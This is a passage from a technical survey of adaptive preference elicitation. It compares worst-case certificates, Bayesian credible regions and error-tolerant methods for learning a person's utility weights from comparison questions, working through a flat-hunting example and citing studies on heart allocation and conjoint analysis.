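In one of their simulations, people with ten weights chose from 5,000 options and sometimes made mistakes, following a logit model. The average loss from taking the recommended option fell from 10.45 before any questions to 1.0 after five to seven comparisons, depending on the method. The counting argument in the previous section implies that learning ten weights to within 0.05 takes at least 21 comparisons for some people, even if the answers are error-free and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The two standards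 are not equivalent, since about a tenth of the original loss remains, but many users would be content with that.

The approach also extends to utilities in which attributes interact. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) used the expected value of information to choose questions in a product-configuration problem with 26 attributes. Each term of their model depended on only a small group of attributes, so most questions could involve just a few at a time.

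Like most rules for learning the weights, the formula takes into account only the next question. Vendrov and colleagues saw this weakness in simulations with film preferences. Searching all possible pairs for the one with the highest expected value of information reduced the loss most over the first two questions. A simple heuristic then overtook it. The heuristic drew two weight vectors at random from the posterior and asked the person to compare the top-scoring film under each. It cut the loss to a tenth in five questions, while the exhaustive search needed six.

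### The best pair to recommend is also the best pair to ask about

A shopping site might show a customer two products so that at least one suits them, or so that their choice reveals as much as possible about what to recommend next. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under certain conditions, the same pair is best for both purposes. The result also holds for larger sets, and for both expected utility and regret.

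The table below illustrates this with the three flats. "As a recommendation" means the person takes whichever flat of the pair they prefer. "As a question" means the person tells the program which one they prefer, and the program may then recommend any of the three. The regret columns give the worst case over all weights or answers.

| Pair | Expected utility as a recommendation | Expected utility as a question | Regret as a recommendation | Regret as a question |
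|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 6.94 | 6.94 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| P and R | 6.78 | 6.82 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Q and R | 6.64 | 6.64 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

P and Q are the best pair for both purposes under expected utility, but P and R are the best pair under regret. The current-solution strategy produced the question about P and Q, which is not the best one by the worst-case standard. The strategy is a heuristic, and Viappiani and Boutilier note that it has no strong guarantee about how much regret the next answer will remove.

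The proof has two steps. First, asking about a pair of options is worth at least as much as recommending the pair, because the program can recommend whichever option the person chose. Second, any question can be turned into a recommendation that is at least as good. For example, if the program asks "P or R?" and the person answers P, the best recommendation is P. If they answer R, the best recommendation is Q, because people who prefer R to P usually like Q even better. If the program instead recommends both P and Q, the person can choose the better one rather than being assigned one based on their answer about P and R. This can't lower the expected utility, and here it raises it from 6.82 to 6.94. Since no question can beat the best recommendation, the pair that makes the best recommendation must also be a best question.

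The second step also gives a way to search for good questions. The program starts with any pair, replaces each option with the best recommendation if the user were to choose that option, and repeats this until the pair stops changing. The final pair may not be the best overall, but if answers are error-free, no replacement makes the pair worse.

The result depends on how people answer:

- With error-free answers, it is exact for sets of any given size. The regret version requires error-free answers, because a wrong one could exclude the true weights.
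- With a constant error rate, it is exact if the program may also use a smaller set. A larger set gives the person more chances to choose badly, so adding an option can reduce the set's value.
- With a logit model, it is approximate. The best pair to recommend is worth at most about 0.28/β less as a question than the best possible question. For β = 10 and scores between 0 and 1, that is 0.028.

The theorem also covers only the next question. A pair that is best for that question may not be the best start to a longer interview.

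When the conditions hold, a recommender system does not have to choose between suggesting products and asking about them. Critics often object to asking people about products that do not exist, but the system has no need to do so. Viappiani and Boutilier show that some set of available options is always at least as valuable a question as any set that includes unavailable ones. A good set contains options that would suit people with different weights, as long as those weights are still plausible. A list of the highest-rated options may not be a good set, because they may all suit the same kind of person.

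### When accurate weights are worth the extra questions

The advantage of aiming for a good choice rather than accurate weights depends on knowing which options are available. The flat-hunter's four answers proved that Q was the best of three flats, but they may not settle the choice if another tenant takes Q or a new flat appears. Over the weights that remain possible, a new flat with scores (10, 3, 1) could be up to 0.90 better than Q or up to 0.69 worse, so the program has to ask again. At the true weights, the new flat is slightly better, at 6.55 against 6.40. Accurate weights would have shown this without another question, and would do the same for most later flats.

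This is why Zilberstein and colleagues wanted accurate weights for allocating donor hearts, where the feasible policies will change. A company designing a product is in a similar position, because it does not yet know which designs it will be able to build or what competitors will sell. Accurate weights also help when a person will be hard to reach again, since someone else can use them to make later decisions on that person's behalf.

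Learning every weight precisely at the start may be wasteful even for repeated decisions. If the person's preferences stay the same, earlier answers remain valid, so each new decision begins with a smaller feasible set or a narrower posterior. Someone who chooses a flat every few years may never answer as many questions as full elicitation requires. Full elicitation at the start would soon save time, however, if software made a hundred choices a day for that person.

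A program can also take a middle course when the future options are uncertain but not completely unknown. Wang and Boutilier note that their methods extend easily from one list of options to several. A Bayesian program could similarly average the expected value of information over the lists that are likely to arise. If every likely flat is close to the centre of town, the program can leave the weight on commute uncertain, because it will hardly affect any choice. As the range of possible lists grows, more weights matter, and the best questions become more like those chosen to learn the weights themselves.

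## What each approach guarantees

Researchers make four kinds of statement about how wrong a program's result could still be when it stops asking questions. In the table, w is the true weight vector, ŵ is its estimate, x* is the person's best option and x̂ is the option the program recommends.

| Statement | Form | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Advance bound | For every w in the starting set, N questions are enough to make ‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ ε | Error-free answers, freely designed questions |
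| After-the-fact certificate | Every w that fits these answers satisfies ‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ ε | No answer wrong by more than the margin δ |
| Credible region | Given these answers, w lies in the region C with probability 1 − α | Correct prior and response model |
| Expected loss | Averaged over the prior and the possible answers, w·(x* − x̂) is at most L | Correct prior and response model |

All four also assume that a weighted sum describes the person's preferences.

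Advance bounds and certificates both hold for anyone who meets their conditions, however unusual that person's weights are. A researcher knows an advance bound, such as the 25-question bound for attribute-by-attribute binary search, before recruiting anyone. A certificate is available only after the person has answered, but methods without an advance bound can also produce one.

Credible regions and expected losses do not rule out errors in individual cases. A 95 percent credible region can miss the true weights of one person in twenty, and a low average loss can include a few large losses. In the previous section, flat Q had an expected regret of 0.39 against flat P but a maximum regret of 3.

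Some bounds on the number of questions are hard to use for planning because they depend on quantities nobody knows beforehand. For example, Wei and colleagues bound the number of questions needed to get the sign of every weight right when weights may be negative, but their bound depends on the size of the person's smallest weight.

### The diameter certificate

Suppose the feasible set has a diameter of at most ε, and the program takes its estimate ŵ from that set. If no answer was wrong by more than δ, the true weights satisfy every constraint and so lie in the set too. Two points in a set are never further apart than its diameter, so

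‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ ε.

Zilberstein and colleagues give this proof for the analytic-centre method, but it works however the program chose its questions.

A bound on utilities follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any option x,

|ŵ·x − w·x| = |(ŵ − w)·x| ≤ ‖ŵ − w‖ ‖x‖ ≤ ε‖x‖.

If the scores of every option form a vector of length 1, as in the heart-transplant study, every estimated utility is within ε of the true one. The loss from a choice depends on how far apart the options are. Since ŵ ranks x̂ at least as high as x*,

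w·(x* − x̂) ≤ (w − ŵ)·(x* − x̂) ≤ ε‖x* − x̂‖.

With six attributes scored from 0 to 1, two options are at most √6 apart, so a weight error of 0.05 can reduce utility by at most 0.12.

A good choice does not generally require accurate weights, but Zilberstein and colleagues identify a case where guaranteeing low regret is equivalent to guaranteeing accurate weights. If weight vectors have length 1 and the available options include every nonnegative score vector of length 1, the maximum regret equals half the square of the largest possible weight error. For example, a maximum regret of 0.00125 corresponds to a largest possible error of 0.05.

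A guarantee on each person's weights also holds for the group's average. If the estimate for each of 26 participants is within ε of that person's true weights, the average of the estimates is within ε of the average of the true weights. Zilberstein and colleagues rely on this when they combine the participants' weights into one utility function.

The certificate can be much larger than the actual error. After the flat-hunter's two answers, the feasible set has a diameter of 0.82, but its centre of gravity is 0.08 from the true weights. Measuring from the centre of gravity to the furthest corner gives a tighter certificate of 0.49. The program cannot tighten this certificate further without more answers or a prior, because a person with weights at that corner would have answered the same way.

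### The argument over worst cases and averages

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that the performance of Bayesian methods depends on the prior, the response model, the rule for choosing questions and the approximation of the posterior. They add that these methods generally estimate uncertainty rather than provide deterministic worst-case guarantees. This is a serious objection when the weights will help decide who receives a donor heart.

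The certificate also depends on an assumption, that no answer was wrong by more than the margin δ. A wider margin makes such an error less likely but limits how small a diameter the program can certify. If the options in each question differ by a vector of length at most 1, correct answers never exclude a weight vector within δ of the true one, so the diameter cannot fall below 2δ unless the true weights are close to the edge of the starting set. Certifying a diameter of 0.02, about what the heart-transplant study required, takes a margin of 0.01 or less.

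The answers in that study suggest that people make larger errors. After the elicitation, each participant answered ten more questions. If the learned weights were within 0.05 of the true ones, a correct answer could contradict them by at most 0.07, because two nonnegative score vectors of length 1 are at most √2 apart. But about 6 percent of the clear preferences contradicted the learned weights by more than 0.1. Either some participants made errors of more than 0.03 on these questions, the learned weights were less accurate than the guarantee implied, or a weighted sum did not describe the participants' preferences well.

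Bayesians also object that the worst case may be a very rare kind of person. After the flat-hunter's two answers, the weights (1, 0, 0), which describe someone who cares only about their commute, determine both the diameter of the feasible set and the maximum regret of flat Q. Very few people have these weights, but the program may have to ask everyone more questions to protect those who do.

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* gives some evidence of how large a drawback this caution can be. Its simulated users state how many times better one alternative is than another, which is more informative than a simple choice. The paper derives a certificate that an alternative that has won all its direct comparisons would also come first after a full set of comparisons, provided its margins are large enough relative to the inconsistency in the answers. The required margin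 is the smallest that works in the worst case.

In the simulations, 83 to 96 percent of such winners came first after a full set of comparisons. The certificate covered at most 22 percent of them, and at most 0.2 percent when there were 11 or more alternatives. With 11 alternatives, even an alternative that wins every comparison by 9 to 1 qualifies for the certificate only if the answers are about three times as consistent as the usual standard requires.

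The paper recommends a Bayesian stopping rule instead, which ends the interview when the posterior probability of losing more than 5 percent of the best alternative's value is at most 10 percent. Depending on the setting, this rule ended 28 to 70 percent of the interviews, and the rest reached the question limit. The rule was far more useful than the certificate, but the accuracy of its stated error rate depended on its prior for the amount of noise in the answers. With a cautious prior, the loss exceeded 5 percent in at most 9.5 percent of the interviews the rule ended. With a prior that expected half as much noise, that share rose to between 17 and 18 percent in the noisiest simulations.

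### When a credible region has its stated coverage

Coverage is the probability, before a person answers, that the resulting region will contain their true weights. It can differ from the posterior probability that the region contains those weights, given the person's answers.

The flat-hunter's first two questions show the difference. With an error rate of 10 percent, both answers are correct with probability 0.81, so the feasible set has 81 percent coverage whatever the user's weights. But after the two yes answers, the feasible set had a posterior probability of only 69 percent under a uniform prior. A yes followed by a no would have left a feasible set twice as large, with a posterior probability of 89 percent. Under the uniform prior, the smaller kind of set comes up 39 percent of the time and the larger kind 61 percent, so the average posterior probability is 81 percent.

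If people's weights follow the prior and their answers follow the response model, a 1 − α credible region has coverage 1 − α averaged over the prior. Harris and Breheny (2025) give a short general proof in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*. By construction, the region contains the true weights with probability 1 − α after every possible sequence of answers, so averaging over the sequences also gives 1 − α. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves the same result and notes that it holds for several unknown quantities at once.

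The posterior has its stated coverage even if the program chooses each question based on earlier answers and stops at any point, because these decisions depend on the true weights only through the answers, which the posterior already takes into account. If the posterior is approximate, such as the normal distribution in the ellipsoidal method, the stated coverage is only approximate.

The proof establishes 95 percent coverage only on average over people, not for each person. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, shows that coverage is above the stated rate for people near the prior mean and can approach zero for people far from it. Estimating the prior from other people's data does not remove the problem. Hoff points out that unusual cases often matter most, such as students who need help or counties with high levels of radon. The same may be true of a patient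 with unusual values, who has the most to lose from standard advice.

### A misplaced prior for one weight

Suppose a flat-hunter cares only about commute and space, with weights w and 1 − w. The program's prior for w is normal with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.10, because it comes from a town where most people work at home. This flat-hunter's true value of w is 0.55, three standard deviations above the mean.

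To test whether w exceeds a number c, the program can offer flats with scores (1 − c, 0) and (0, c), whose utilities differ by w − c. Under the logit model with β = 10, an answer to a well-balanced question is about as informative as a measurement of w with a standard deviation of 0.20. If z is the average of n such measurements, the posterior is normal with

mean = (4 × 0.25 + n × z)/(n + 4) and standard deviation = 0.20/√(n + 4).

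The prior therefore counts as four answers that all point to 0.25. In general, a prior with standard deviation τ counts as (0.20/τ)² answers. The table gives the coverage of the 95 percent credible interval for this flat-hunter and for someone whose true weight equals the prior mean.

| Answers | Average estimate for this flat-hunter | Coverage for this flat-hunter | Coverage for a person at the prior mean |
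|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 48% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 66% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 79% | 97% |
| 40 | 0.52 | 86% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 91% | 95% |

Coverage for this flat-hunter reaches 90 percent after about 70 answers. The true figures are probably worse, because a program with a misplaced prior also asks poorly balanced questions. If it starts by testing whether w exceeds 0.25, the answer gives only 18 percent as much information about this person's weight as the answer to a balanced question would.

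These answers are about a single weight. A model with six attributes has five weights to learn, so 40 questions provide only about eight answers per weight. With that many, coverage for a weight this far from its prior mean is about 61 percent.

If the prior describes the population correctly, only about one person in 370 is this far from the mean, and the higher coverage for typical people offsets their low coverage. But if the program is moved to a town where most people's weights are near 0.55, nearly everyone gets the low coverage, even though the program still calculates 95 percent, as it did in the first town.

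A wider prior makes the interval more reliable with little loss of precision. With a standard deviation of 0.20 instead of 0.10, the prior carries as much weight as one answer. For this flat-hunter, coverage after ten answers rises from 66 to 94 percent, while the interval becomes only 13 percent wider.

### What consistency promises

A posterior is consistent if all its probability concentrates around the true weights as answers accumulate. This requires a correct response model, a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true weights, and questions that keep providing information about every weight. If the prior gives zero probability to quiet mattering more than commute, that probability stays zero under Bayes' rule, however many answers are collected.

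Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, study this last condition for programs that choose each measurement using earlier results. In their main model, each measurement is a weighted sum plus normal noise. They prove that the prior's influence disappears if the prior density is continuous and positive at the truth, and if the information in the least-explored direction grows without limit and faster than the logarithm of the information in the best-explored direction.

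The prior's influence can fade very slowly. A program that mostly repeats whichever action looks best may try an inferior action only about log n times in n rounds, so the prior still affects its estimate of that action long after it has stopped mattering for the action it chooses most. Similarly, an elicitation program that asks only about the leading options may learn enough to recommend a flat while its estimates of some weights still come mostly from the prior.

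Du and colleagues also found that coverage can fail even after the prior's influence has faded. This can happen when the amount of information the program collects in each direction varies unpredictably between runs, for example when it keeps choosing between two equally good actions. The credible interval then matches the standard confidence interval, but neither has its stated coverage. Their theorems apply to numerical measurements and some related kinds of data, but not to comparison queries with a logit model.

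### Combining the guarantees

If some constraints are certain, such as nonnegative weights, the prior can be uniform on the set they define and zero elsewhere. *On the frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible intervals for lower bounded means* (2008) studies this approach for a single unknown number that cannot be negative, measured with symmetric noise. A 1 − α credible interval then has coverage of at least 1 − 3α/2, so a 90 percent interval contains the true value at least 85 percent of the time, whatever that value is. A normal prior offers no such minimum. The result does not automatically extend to several weights learned from comparisons.

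**Considering several priors.** The flat-hunter's two yes answers gave the order commute, space, quiet a probability of 94, 69 or 37 percent, depending on which of three priors the program used. A cautious program could report the lowest figure, but that figure depends on which priors it includes. If it includes every prior on the feasible set, one of them puts all its probability on the weights where the recommendation does worst, so the largest expected regret equals the maximum regret. With a smaller set of priors, the largest expected regret lies between the expected regret under any one of them and the maximum regret.

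In simulations, Sauré and Vielma found that the ellipsoidal method kept its advantage over other geometric methods when its prior was not centred on the true population mean. This is reassuring about the method's relative accuracy, but it does not guarantee coverage.

Bourdache and colleagues combine the two standards differently. They calculate the expected regret of a recommendation against each rival under the posterior, then take the largest of these values. The program stops once this largest value, for the best available recommendation, falls below a threshold. This covers the worst case over rivals, but each value is still an average over the weights and so depends on the prior.

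**Giving a worst-case set a probability.** Vayanos and colleagues allow the errors in K answers to add up to at most a budget Γ, and look for the worst case within that budget. If each option's perceived utility contains normal noise with standard deviation σ, they suggest

Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

to keep the total error within budget with probability p, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. For ten questions, σ = 0.05 and p = 0.95, the budget is 0.37. The formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so it is better treated as a guide than as an exact guarantee.

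A confidence interval can use a prior without relying on it for coverage. In 1963 the statistician John Pratt found the interval for a normal mean that has the smallest expected width under a prior, among all intervals with exact coverage for every true value. A bad prior makes the interval wider but does not reduce its coverage. Hoff applies a later version to radon measurements from 916 households in 82 Minnesota counties, using a prior for each county based on the other counties. These intervals were narrower than the standard ones in 77 counties, and the standard ones were 30 percent wider on average. Both kinds have exact 95 percent coverage in every county if the measurements within a county are normally distributed.

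Statisticians have extended the idea to regression coefficients and to proportions in yes-or-no data. *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions* (Cortinovis, 2024) designs priors for which the region returns to the standard interval when an observation is extreme, so a badly wrong prior does little harm. These methods do not directly cover weights learned from an adaptive series of comparisons.

A basic confidence set for comparisons is still easy to construct if the error rate is constant. Suppose a person answers 20 questions, and each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of four or fewer wrong answers is 96 percent. So the set of all weight vectors that contradict at most four answers contains the true weights with at least that probability, whoever the person is. A program could choose the questions using a posterior and use this set to state the guarantee.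 The diameter proof then applies with 96 percent confidence.

This protection makes the set larger, since it must include the weights left by each of the 4,845 ways of discarding four of the 20 answers. The number of questions must also be fixed beforehand. A program that stopped as soon as the set looked small could stop more often after misleading answers, which would lower the coverage. If errors are more common on close choices, an allowance of four in 20 answers may be far too small for a program that keeps asking balanced questions.

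## What happens when answers are wrong

A certificate holds only if no answer was wrong by more than the margin, and few people answer a whole questionnaire that accurately. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 10 questions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. It rises to 87 percent in 40 questions, which is about the average number in the heart-transplant study.

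### How one error spreads

Suppose a flat-hunter cares only about commute, with weight w, and space, with weight 1 − w, and the true value of w is 0.55. A program searches for w by halving its possible range with each question. The first question is whether w is at least 0.5, and the person correctly answers yes. The second is whether w is at least 0.75, and the person answers yes by mistake. The feasible range now runs from 0.75 to 1, which excludes the true weight.

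The program next tests 0.875, 0.8125, 0.781 and 0.766. The person correctly answers no each time, which shrinks the range to between 0.75 and 0.766. The program estimates w at 0.758 and certifies that this is off by at most 0.008. The actual error is 0.21, and further correct answers will only move the estimate closer to 0.75.

The example also shows why early mistakes do the most harm. If the person makes no other mistakes, the estimate ends up at the threshold of the question they got wrong. A wrong answer to the first question can therefore cause an error of up to 0.5, compared with only 0.03 for the fifth. With three attributes, the estimate ends up on the line of the mistaken cut. If the original flat-hunter had wrongly put space ahead of commute, the nearest remaining weights would have been (0.425, 0.425, 0.15), 0.18 from the true ones.

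The program doesn't detect the error, because some weights still fit whichever answer it receives. But the four noes in a row are some evidence of a mistake. If the answer about 0.75 had been right and every weight in the remaining range equally likely, the probability of that run would have been only 1 in 16.

Unlike a cutting-plane method, a Bayesian posterior takes this clue into account. With a uniform prior and an error rate of 10 percent, the probability that w is below 0.75 rises from 12 percent just after the mistaken answer to 66 percent after the four noes.

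### The polyhedral method as Bayesian updating

Toubia and colleagues derive the polyhedral method from Bayes' rule using two assumptions. Let Ω₀ be the starting polyhedron, Ω the feasible set after the answers so far, and |Ω₀| and |Ω| their volumes. The assumptions are

- a uniform prior: p(w) = 1/|Ω₀| if w is in Ω₀, and 0 otherwise
- error-free answers: p(answers | w) = 1 if w is in Ω, and 0 otherwise.

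The product of the two is 1/|Ω₀| inside Ω and 0 outside it. Its total over all w is |Ω|/|Ω₀|, and dividing by this total gives

p(w | answers) = 1/|Ω| if w is in Ω, and 0 otherwise.

The posterior is therefore uniform over the feasible set. After the original flat-hunter's two answers, its density is six times the prior density in one sixth of the triangle and zero everywhere else. Once a weight vector's likelihood is zero, no later answer can raise its probability, so a single error permanently excludes the true weights.

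The equivalence applies to how the polyhedral method records answers, but not to everything it does with them. For example, it uses the analytic centre of the feasible set, whereas the posterior average is the set's centre of gravity.

The prior and the response model are separate assumptions, so researchers can relax either one and keep the other.

| | Error-free answers | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
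| Uniform prior | One feasible set with all points equally probable (the 2004 method) | Weighted average of uniform distributions over many feasible sets |
| Informative prior | One feasible set with some points more probable than others | Weighted average over many feasible sets, adjusted for the prior |

In their wine study, Toubia and colleagues estimated weights with only an informative prior, with only an error rate, and with neither. Using both required too much computation for a data set of that size.

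### Averaging over feasible sets

To allow for errors, the 2007 method of Toubia and colleagues treats each answer as either truthful or random. With J options, the probability of a truthful answer is

α = (Jα′ − 1)/(J − 1)

where α′ is the probability of picking the best option. The method averages over one feasible set for every selection of answers that might be truthful, and a set based on s of the q answers gets a weight proportional to αˢ(1 − α)^(q − s). The true weights stay in every set that leaves out the mistaken answers.

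The drawback is the number of sets, which reaches 65,536 after 16 questions. In the wine study, the program worked through the sets in order of weight and stopped after one second.

Treating all questions as balanced also causes errors, because the formula then depends on how many answers a set uses and not on how well they fit together. In the example with the four noes, the sets that leave out the mistaken answer have a combined weight of 0.2 whatever the person answers later, unless some sets become empty. The formula therefore gives a probability of at most 20 percent that w is below 0.75, compared with 66 percent under exact updating. The method's own questions should be better balanced than these, which would reduce the discrepancy.

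### Reversing some of the answers

In 2013, Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair proposed a way to handle wrong answers without using probabilities. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* describes their method as keeping every weight vector that fits the answers after at most a fraction ρ of them are reversed. The method allows for mistakes of any size, as long as they make up no more than that fraction of the answers.

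The program recomputes the set from all the answers each time, so the set can grow as well as shrink. With ρ = 0.1, it allows no reversals for the first nine questions and one from the tenth. An early mistake excludes the true weights until the tenth answer, when they become feasible again if the person has made no other errors.

The fraction ρ needs to be higher than the expected error rate. If 10 percent of answers are wrong on average, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two of the first ten are wrong, but ρ = 0.1 allows for only one.

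The resulting set is usually not a polyhedron and may be in several pieces, so the program has to describe it with yes-or-no variables. This makes it harder to find a centre and a longest direction. Bertsimas and O'Hair choose questions by choice balance alone, checking every pair of products to find the cut that passes closest to a generalised analytic centre.

Vayanos and colleagues also consider the method too cautious. It can reverse an answer about two very different options as easily as one about two nearly equal options, although a mistake is much less likely when the options are very different.

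### Limiting the size of errors

The error margin δ of Zilberstein and colleagues has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It keeps the feasible set a polyhedron and allows for a small error in every answer, but a misread question can easily cause an error larger than δ, which excludes the true weights from the set as before.

Small errors also add up when the program combines answers, as it does in sieving. In the earlier example, adding one inequality to twice another ruled out the flat with scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.9). If each inequality may be off by up to δ, the combination may be off by up to 3δ. With δ = 0.05, the discarded flat could be up to 0.15 better than the one the program kept.

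If the multipliers in a combination sum to B, the error can reach Bδ. The original procedure doesn't limit B, so even a tiny δ can lead to a serious mistake. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore propose using only combinations whose multipliers sum to at most a chosen B. They prove that a discarded option is then better than the current favourite by at most Bδ, plus a small tolerance that the program uses in its calculations. With this limit, however, the program may discard fewer options in each round, and the proven bound on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

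Vayanos and colleagues' robust elicitation instead limits the total error to a budget Γ. All of that error can come from one bad answer, or it can be spread over many slightly wrong ones. The feasible set is again a single polyhedron, so the program needs neither the thousands of sets in the 2007 method nor the separate pieces in the 2013 one.

The method also chooses questions cautiously. For each possible question, the program

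- considers every answer the person could give,
- finds the option with the highest guaranteed utility after that answer, and
- scores the question by the answer that leaves this guarantee lowest.

It then asks the question with the highest score. Vayanos and colleagues also have a version that minimises maximum regret.

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) used the method with a budget that grows with the square root of the number of questions. For the noise level and probability used earlier (σ = 0.05 and p = 0.95), the budget rises from 0.12 for one question to 0.37 for ten. As with reversed answers, the growing budget can bring back weights the program had excluded.

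The drawback is that someone has to supply the size of the noise. If they set it too low, the set may exclude the true weights. It can even become empty, which at least shows that something in the model is wrong.

### Asking the same question again

Repeating questions is the simplest way to handle wrong answers, but as the binary search showed, it can multiply the number of questions, especially when the choices are close. Ge and colleagues prove that if the program cannot choose the pairs and receives only near-ties, the number of answers it needs can grow exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable share of wrong predictions. This holds even if the program only has to predict the person's preferences, without learning the weights.

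Majority voting also assumes that errors are independent. A person who remembers the question may repeat their earlier answer, right or wrong. Asking about the same trade-off with different flats makes this less likely.

### When the response model is wrong

Bayesian methods tolerate only the kinds of errors their response model describes. The simplest mistake in a response model is a wrong error rate. Suppose a program asks ten times, with different flats, whether commute counts more than space, and gets six yeses and four noes. Each no cancels a yes, leaving two yeses. Starting from even odds, a program that assumes a 10 percent error rate calculates odds of 9², or 81 to 1, that commute counts more. If the true error rate is 30 percent, the odds should be only (7/3)², or about 5 to 1.

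Estimates of the weights can be less sensitive to a wrong assumption about the error rate. Toubia and colleagues simulated 500 people and varied the error rate their method assumed. Accuracy hardly changed over a wide range, and fell only when the assumed rate implied almost random answers or almost no errors. The method also assumed that the error rate was constant, which was wrong because the simulated people followed a logit model.

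Statements about uncertainty depend more on the error rate, as the earlier simulations of stopping rules showed. A program can also put a prior on the error rate and learn it from the answers. Toubia and colleagues described this option but used a single fixed rate to keep their first test simple.

Systematic errors are more serious than random ones because they do not cancel out. Random utility models, which include the logit model, assume that people choose the option with the highest utility after adding random noise. According to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), these models differ in the noise distribution they assume. In the usual versions, the noise favours neither option, so the mistakes balance out over many answers.

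Suppose instead that the flat-hunter with w = 0.55 favours whichever flat is listed first, choosing it 73 percent of the time when the two are equally good. Under a logit model with β = 10, this has the same effect as adding 0.1 to the first flat's utility. If the program always lists the flat with the better commute first, the answers look like those of someone with w = 0.65.

The program's credible interval then shrinks around the wrong value. With a flat prior and well-balanced questions, a 95 percent interval contains the true weight about 65 percent of the time after 10 answers, 11 percent after 40, and almost never after 100. More answers would eventually correct a misplaced prior, but they make this problem worse. A cutting-plane method would also converge on 0.65.

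According to the lecture slides *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a misspecified model generally converges to the version closest to the observed choices in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly predicted probabilities match actual ones. That version may predict choices quite well and still have the wrong weights.

Questionnaire design can remove some systematic errors. Johnston and colleagues randomised how they presented each pair, which turns a tendency to choose the first option into something closer to random error. Randomisation doesn't help if a person misreads a high score for quiet as a high level of noise.

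Even correct answers can lead to errors if the program assumes the wrong model of preferences. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* treats mistaken responses as one of three sources of inconsistency. It gives examples in which a person follows cumulative prospect theory but the program assumes a simpler theory, so the feasible set excludes the person's true preferences.

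For instance, a person might value money in proportion to the amount but treat a 5 percent chance as if it were 10 percent. They would prefer a 5 percent chance of £100 to £6 for certain, because they would value the gamble at £10. A program that assumes expected utility would infer that 5 percent of the value of £100 is at least the value of £6. This rules out the person's true valuation, although they answered as they meant to. In a Bayesian method based on the same theory, each such answer would make that valuation less probable.

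### A third answer that contradicts the first two

The original flat-hunter has answered that commute counts at least as much as space, and space at least as much as quiet. The program now offers two flats, scored (0, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0) on commute, space and quiet, to test whether quiet counts at least as much as commute. The person chooses the first flat, the quiet one. This is a serious mistake, because the person's true utility is 0.30 for that flat and 0.70 for the other.

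The polyhedral method would not have selected this question, because the line w3 = w1 touches the feasible set only at a corner. A questionnaire written in advance might include it. A Bayesian program might select it too, since at an error rate of 10 percent the answer still provides 0.31 bits of information.

The three answers together imply w1 ≥ w2 ≥ w3 ≥ w1, which is possible only if all three weights are equal. The feasible set is then the single point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its diameter is zero, so the program would certify these weights as exact, even though the true weights are 0.29 away.

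With a uniform prior and an error rate of 10 percent, the posterior depends on how many of the three answers each order of importance makes correct. Three orders make two answers correct:

- commute, space, quiet
- space, quiet, commute
- quiet, commute, space.

Under each of these, the probability of the observed answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Under each of the other three orders, only one answer is correct, and the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. Dividing by the total of 0.27 gives the first three orders a posterior probability of 30 percent each and the others about 3 percent each. The posterior average is also (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the posterior shows that this estimate is very uncertain.

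The table compares the repairs on the same three answers. The budget of 0.20 comes from applying Vayanos and colleagues' formula to three questions, with the noise and probability used above.

| Method | Weights that remain possible | Share of the triangle | Diameter | True weights included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free feasible set | Equal weights only | 0% | 0 | No |
| Error margin, δ = 0.1 | A small triangle around equal weights | 3% | 0.24 | No |
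| Error budget, Γ = 0.20 | Largest and smallest weights differ by at most 0.20 | 8% | 0.33 | No |
| One answer reversed | The three orders that make two answers correct | 50% | 1.41 | Yes |
| Posterior, 10% error rate | All, with 90% of the probability on those three orders | 100% | 1.41 | Yes |

The margin and the budget fail because the mistake, at 0.40, was too large for them. Allowing one reversed answer keeps the true weights in the feasible set, but the set's diameter is then no smaller than it was before the first question.

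A Bayesian program's conclusion from the contradiction would change with a different response model. Under the logit model with β = 10, the three answers are nine times as likely from someone with equal weights as from someone with the flat-hunter's true weights, because people contradict themselves most often when the choices are close. This inference is sensible in general but misleading here. The contradiction is also evidence about the person's reliability. If error rates of 5 and 20 percent had seemed equally likely beforehand, the higher rate would now have a probability of 77 percent.

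Suppose the program repeats the last question and the person now chooses the flat with the better commute. With the constant error rate of 10 percent, the two opposite answers cancel, and the order commute, space, quiet returns to its earlier probability of 69 percent. If the program allows one reversed answer, only that order remains feasible. If it assumes no errors, the feasible set is still the single point of equal weights, because that point also satisfies the new inequality.

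## What each approach has to compute

After each answer, the person waits while the program updates its record of the answers, finds a centre or estimate, and chooses the next question. Many of the methods that tolerate wrong answers need more computation for this than methods that keep a single feasible set.

| Method | Updating the record | Finding a centre or estimate | Choosing the question |
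|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedral and analytic-centre methods | Add one inequality | Newton's method | Find the longest axis, then solve two knapsack problems or apply a formula |
| Coordinate-wise polyhedral method | Add one inequality | Smallest ball around the set, once per round | Solve linear equations |
| Minimax regret | Add one inequality | Linear or mixed-integer programs | Use the strongest rival already found |
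| Iterative sieving | One linear program per remaining option, once per round | Top-ranked option so far | Next comparison in the sort |
| Mixture of feasible sets | Double the number of sets | One centre per set | One axis per set |
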